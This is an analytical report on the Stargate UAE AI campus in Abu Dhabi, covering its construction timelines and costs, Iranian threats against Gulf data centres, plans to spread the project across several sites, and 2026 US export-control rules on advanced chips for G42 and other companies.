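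Epoch AI estimated the December date by comparing the site with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster. The Ajman building was due in December 2026, so Epoch AI expected all three to be ready then. The method is sensible when company statements are vague, but the Ajman project was more than a year late, and the comparison uses images from three months before the war.

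The January 2028 estimate for the full gigawatt is weaker. It requires eight more buildings of 100 megawatts each, and Epoch AI had seen no sign of them by November 2025. Epoch AI allows about a year and a half per building, the time it expects the first two to take. To meet the January 2028 date, the last of the eight would have had to start by about July 2026, during the war. There is no public evidence that any of the eight had started by then.

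If all eight started in December 2026, the same pace would give a date of mid-2028, or later if the starts were staggered. Al Naqbi's October 2025 target works out at October 2028, nine months after Epoch AI's estimate of January 2028, and developers don't usually overestimate how long their own projects will take. Epoch AI's estimate now looks optimistic. Chip supply could cause further delays, though Washington has since eased its export rules.

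### What it would cost

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts. Reuters puts the total at $30 billion in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, September 2026). The estimates equal about $38 million and $30 million per megawatt, respectively.

Neither source breaks down its total. Both totals presumably include the chips, because they are well above the normal cost of buildings, power equipment and cooling, which is very roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. Different assumptions about chip prices could easily explain the $8 billion gap. Both totals also exclude the campus's other 4 gigawatts, which would cost a further $120 billion to $150 billion at the same rates, before any extra spending on protection.

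### Is the first 200 megawatts running, and for whom?

The latest press mentions still treat the opening as a future event. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire press release of 17 November, says the first 200 megawatts are "supposed to be live this year". This is weak evidence that the campus had not opened by then, since the release may have repeated an old date. The lack of an announcement is stronger evidence, because the UAE has publicised this project at every stage, even reporting the weight of the steel, and would have little reason to open the first buildings quietly unless it was worried about prompting an Iranian attack.

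The intended user of the capacity is also less clear than in May 2025. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. But Fattah and colleagues write that OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the Stargate name from newer projects, and that the name is reportedly no longer used for the campus's first phase. OpenAI has not said that it is leaving. In September it told Bloomberg and Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE, but gave no date or amount of capacity.

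Winston Ma, an AI investor and New York University professor, warned in the same Bloomberg story that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers, Gulf mega-projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". This risk is greater for the other 4 gigawatts than for the first 200 megawatts, because the latter had a named user from the start.

### The war reaches the Gulf's data centres

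The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host US forces. Data centres were among the first commercial targets. On 2 March Amazon said that two of its data centres in the UAE had been "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment.

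Cloud companies normally keep copies of a customer's data and software in several buildings, so the others can take over if one fails. In March several buildings failed at once. This defeated the standard backup arrangements and caused disruption far outside the region, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), an analysis for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography.

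The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, went on to threaten the American technology companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports a further attack one day after the threat.

Iran threatened the Abu Dhabi campus in a video released on 3 April. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a military spokesman, said that if the US attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would strike energy and technology sites in Israel and "similar companies in the region that have American shareholders". He said they would face "complete and utter annihilation", according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. The video then showed a satellite image of the campus construction site, with a caption claiming that nothing stays hidden from Iran.

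The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) mentions the condition attached to Iran's threat in its text but not in its headline. The condition matters because Iran was trying to deter an American attack on its power plants, and chose the campus because the United States would not want to lose it.

The map in the video was accurate. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, which hosts US troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. Reuters says the location was not previously public, but secrecy would not have protected a ten-square-mile site in the desert from a country with access to satellite images. Being close to the base could put the campus at risk from missiles aimed at the runway, although it may also benefit from the base's air defences.

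Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), written during a ceasefire in April, argues that the threat was more than rhetoric because the IRGC had already hit commercial data centres. Later events support this. In July Iran said it had fired missiles at two Amazon data centres in Bahrain. Iran's satellite pictures showed heavy damage, and Bloomberg found that independent European Space Agency images supported the claim, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The US and Iran were exchanging strikes again by early September. There are no reports of a hit on the campus.

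### The revised plan

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Reuters reported the result on 11 September 2026, based on six unnamed people who included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. The UAE now expects to spread most of the project over several sites, although Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan or what it would do to costs and dates. The number of sources varies from one part of the plan to another:

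| Part of the plan | Reuters' sources | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| A network of data centres across the UAE in place of one campus | Four people | Likely |
| First phase continues, with added protection from air attack | An industry executive and a person briefed on the matter | Expected |
| Interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming | Three people | Part of the redesign |
| The most sensitive data, such as the military's, held inside mountains | The same two as for the first phase | Under consideration |
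| Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling | One person | Likely |

Officials are also considering putting some of the other facilities underground.

G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This is compatible with everything Reuters reported, because the first phase could be going ahead as planned while officials rethink the other 4 gigawatts, which had no confirmed schedule. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

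Reuters' account of what officials are discussing is probably right, since G42 did not deny the dispersal when asked, but what they will eventually build is much less certain. The headline of Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, presents the change as already happening. It also refers to the wrong part of the project, because the $30 billion is for Stargate UAE, which Reuters' sources expect to stay where it is.

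The Middle East Institute had argued that Iran's attacks failed because the reasons for the Gulf's AI plans had not changed and Gulf governments would press on. So far, that argument has been right about the decision to build. If Reuters' sources are right, it was less accurate about the design, because a few drones and a video have led the UAE to reconsider building a single campus.

### What dispersal would gain and cost

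The main benefit is that no single attack could destroy all 5 gigawatts. The later sites could also be farther from Al Dhafra, and a smaller data centre is a less valuable target. Saudi Arabia's Humain was already planning this way. According to Digitimes, its chief executive said it had secured more than 200 plots of land and was relying on distance and several fibre-optic routes to limit disruption.

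Amazon's experience in March shows the limits of dispersing data centres. Its sites were already in separate places, and Iran hit three of them at about the same time. Dispersal works best against an enemy with few weapons or poor information, but Iran has plenty of drones and has shown it can find these sites. All of the UAE is within its range. The mountains that could shelter the most sensitive data are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which are closer to the Iranian coast than Al Dhafra is. The protection of solid rock may well justify being closer to Iran, but only for facilities built inside it.

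Dispersal also makes air defence more expensive, because each site needs its own cover or has to compete for a limited stock of interceptors. Every site also needs its own grid connection, cooling, fibre links and guards. Dispersal would also make it harder to train large AI models, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which is much easier within one site than between sites many kilometres apart. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among sites. A network of sites would therefore suit the original aim of serving nearby countries better than it would suit very large training runs.

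American officials would also have more sites to check, because G42 would have to keep its promises about screened staff, Western hardware and monitored workloads at every one. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to be welcome at a data centre that is inside a mountain and handles Emirati military data.

The only published price for protection covers the simplest measures, not interceptors, tunnelling or duplicate power supplies. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Bloomberg that walls and protection for servers add about 5–7% to the cost of a data centre. Based on cost estimates for Stargate UAE, that would be $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion, or much less if the percentage applies only to the buildings, not the chips.

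The UAE could also spread its risk by building data centers abroad. G42 already had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as at home, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*, and it has plans in France, Italy and Kazakhstan. Building abroad would protect G42's business but would not advance the UAE's ambition to be a computing hub.

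If the plan goes ahead as Reuters describes it, the 5 gigawatts will be the total for a national network, not the size of the largest AI campus outside the US. The network's largest known site would be Stargate UAE, at 1 gigawatt. That is still more than twice the planned size of the biggest Chinese site in Epoch AI's November updates, so the UAE might still be able to claim the largest campus outside the US, at a smaller size. The UAE's planned national total would be smaller than what Humain plans for Saudi Arabia.

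## July to December 2026: easier chip access and a deadline for G42 to become a US company

Since 10 July 2026, the companies due to run Stargate UAE have been able to bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence, under a BIS rule that also moved the country into a more trusted export category. G42's own approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, and BIS has said that G42 must become a US company by then or apply to keep its status.

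### What the July rule changed

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which goods can go there without an individual licence. The UAE was in D:3, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for those that raise concerns about missile technology. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* moved it from both to A:5, a group of NATO countries and other allies. Exporters to the UAE can now use more "licence exceptions", standing permissions that replace individual licences. Until July, for instance, they could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati defence show.

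The change of country group alone would also have freed most chip sales to the UAE from the licence requirement. For the most advanced AI chips, BIS was enforcing that requirement on exports to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6, and on sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. BIS therefore added a provision to keep the requirement for the UAE. Exporters can ship without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved names.

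Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) missed this provision when it said the Commerce Department had "lifted restrictions" on exporting advanced chips to the UAE. The rule "does not generally ease" chip exports to the country, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that many Emirati companies could benefit less than the headlines implied. Reuters reported the change accurately on the first day, listing who no longer needed licences in Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

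Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a licence exception for some military equipment, satellites and industrial goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Other goods under STA? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
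| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS promises favourable review | No | None given |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and other private companies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them | Not applicable |

The list does not limit the number of chips, so until April G42 is no longer held to the 35,000 GB300s it was allowed in November 2025. The rule also leaves out the draft figure of 500,000 chips a year. The lack of a limit removes the main legal obstacle to filling the first 200 megawatts with chips, although G42 has not published how many it has received.

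Cost may now be a bigger obstacle than permission. Just Security assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost a year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

G42's approval covers deliveries within the UAE, but not to the company's sites abroad. It should fit the plan to disperse the campus, because a note to the list lets approved companies receive goods at any of their Emirati addresses. The note refers only to STA, which G42 does not have, but this looks like a drafting error. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, is not on the list, but that shouldn't matter if it only provides the buildings, because approval depends on who receives and uses the chips.

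### Two shipments, one to Oracle and one to an unlisted company

Suppose an American supplier wants to send GB300 servers to Oracle's Emirati subsidiary for use at Stargate UAE. Oracle is on the list, and its approval covers its subsidiaries. The end users must also be on the list, and the most likely ones, OpenAI and G42, are. A separate purchaser, or a middleman who only handles the goods in transit, does not have to be on it. The supplier also checks part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts certain uses and users even when the recipient has approval. If nothing there applies, it can ship the servers without asking BIS for permission.

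If the same servers were going to a private cloud company in Dubai that is not on the list, the supplier would have to apply for a licence, as it did before July, and BIS could refuse or attach conditions. The same would be true for an Emirati state-owned company, because the approval for government agencies doesn't cover it. G42 can't avoid the licence requirement by receiving chips for an unlisted end user, since every end user must have approval.

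The Dubai company could also apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role. BIS has not specified what an application should contain, but the law firm Latham & Watkins advises applicants to describe their compliance programme, corporate structure and intended use of the chips.

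BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, confirmed that the licence requirement covers companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's office in Dubai would need a licence too.

### The April 2027 deadline

The binding text of the BIS rule ends the approvals for G42 and Core42 automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after 10 July 2026, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The condition about becoming "U.S. companies" appears only in the preamble, which explains the rule. Even if G42 became American in March 2027, BIS would probably still have to publish a notice for its approval to continue. The law firm Covington simplifies this when it writes that the approvals expire unless the companies become American first. Morgan Lewis mistakenly gives the date as "270 days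 after April 6, 2027", which would be January 2028.

BIS did not define "U.S. companies". Whether G42 qualifies could depend on where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. Just Security quotes a reported Emirati promise that G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", which points to ownership. In its rules on Chinese customers, BIS looks at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. If it applied the same test here, a new American subsidiary under an Abu Dhabi parent would still count as Emirati.

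A lapse would affect new deliveries. The rule would not require G42 to return chips it already had, and G42 could still seek ordinary licences. The American companies' approvals have no end date, so Oracle and OpenAI could keep bringing chips to the campus as long as G42 was neither the recipient nor an end user. But Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the Stargate UAE chips, so the partners might have to change who owns or operates them.

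### Talks about American ownership

G42 began looking for American shareholders soon after the rule came out. The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-July that the company was considering selling some of its shares to US investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On 3 September, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars.

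The next day, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to create a new corporate entity in the United States. G42 had made no final decision, and its spokesperson declined to comment on confidential discussions. There appears to be no later news of a buyer or an agreed structure.

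G42 already has two American investors, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, so another minority stake may not satisfy BIS. A majority sale would be a much bigger step for the UAE, because it would give foreigners control of its main AI company. Completing one by April would be hard unless G42 already has a buyer. I think an application to BIS is more likely, perhaps with a partial sale or a restructuring as evidence of progress. G42 would need to apply by about 2 March to allow for the 30-day decision and five-day notice.

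American ownership would put G42 more firmly under American law and make its removal from the list less likely, but BIS could still amend the list at any time and remove the company. The Next Web therefore overstates the protection when it argues that American ownership is attractive because it is "the only structure that does not need renewing".

### Why the government eased the rules, and who objected

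BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives mainly diplomatic and military reasons. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner since 2024, and it supported Operation Epic Fury, the American-Israeli campaign against Iran. BIS also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and says the country has reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American data centres. In the rule, BIS adds that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and that Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion.

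Only the commitment against diversion and the officer directly concern chip security, and neither is a new condition for G42. Under the old system, BIS could attach security terms to each licence and refuse the next one if G42 broke them. Just Security objects that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return for the removal of those terms, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. This is a strong objection, though the April deadline restores some of Washington's leverage. G42's monitoring system may also help, but it is voluntary.

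Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes, the groups of states that coordinate restrictions on weapons-related goods. In the rule, BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in trade controls. Greenberg Traurig, which advises exporters, still sees "significant risks related to export controls and sanctions evasion in the UAE". Both assessments could be true, because a country can have better controls than its neighbours and still be heavily used by smugglers.

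A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration over licences for companies such as G42. That would speed up deliveries, but officials with doubts about China had used that debate to slow G42's earlier requests. BIS expected the whole rule to save exporters only about 50 licence applications a year, so the concern is about a small number of orders that could be very large.

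Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to G42's chip access and the promise to MGX. She pointed to "reported concerns" about diversion of chips to China and to the Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial. Her statement to Reuters did not cite a case of G42 passing on American chips.

### The promise to MGX

In one sentence of the preamble, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX to export semiconductors and servers to the UAE. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews, highlighted the clause on the day BIS released the rule. The story connected it to MGX's use of World Liberty's stablecoin and reported that Warren wanted Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify.

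The clause has limited legal force. MGX is not on the approved list, and Morgan Lewis points out that MGX's transactions still need individual review. Greenberg Traurig wrongly says that a UAE company "has received" favourable review, when BIS had only stated its intention.

The objection is still serious because BIS promised a named company favourable treatment before judging a particular application, and gave no reason. The general case for helping the UAE doesn't explain why BIS singled out MGX. The clause doesn't prove a bargain with the Trump family either, but BIS could publish its reason if it wants to rebut that suspicion.

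### The November rule on remote access

The July rule left a gap for Chinese customers who rent computing over a network. BIS could previously limit such access through the conditions of a chip licence, but Just Security warned that these limits would disappear for chips that no longer needed a licence. Part 744 still required a licence if an exporter knew the chips would train AI models for military-intelligence or weapons of mass destruction uses in China. A Chinese company with an ordinary commercial purpose could fall outside that restriction.

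BIS closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The same applies to companies with those ties to Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

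The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{H100s}$$

That is less than 1% of the computing capacity planned for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. Smaller rentals need no licence under this rule, but a Chinese company would need one to rent a large part of the campus.

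The rule applies worldwide. BIS placed it in part 744, which companies on the approved list must still follow under the July rule. If G42 received chips for permitted customers and later rented 2,000 H100-equivalents to a Beijing company, it would need a licence for the change of use. Splitting the chips between sites might not avoid this, because BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources and work as a unified whole. The dispersed Emirati network now under discussion could fit that description.

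Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems.

This addresses much of Just Security's objection about remote access, but enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. Export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so an operator can't safely ignore obvious warning signs. The rule does little to address other objections to the July decision, such as those about theft of AI models from Emirati data centres or the favour shown to MGX.

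The UAE is not among the five countries that the November rule newly subjects to chip licensing: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. None of the main changes listed by Morrison Foerster removes G42 from the approved list. BIS had relied on part of Biden's AI Diffusion framework to keep requiring licences for unlisted Emirati companies' most advanced chips. The November rule repeals most of that framework, so whether those licences are still required depends on the new rule's wording.

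BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think-tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement suggests that Commerce was distancing itself from the restriction. If so, G42 may find the department sympathetic in the spring, though the president's national security adviser will also have a say. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.
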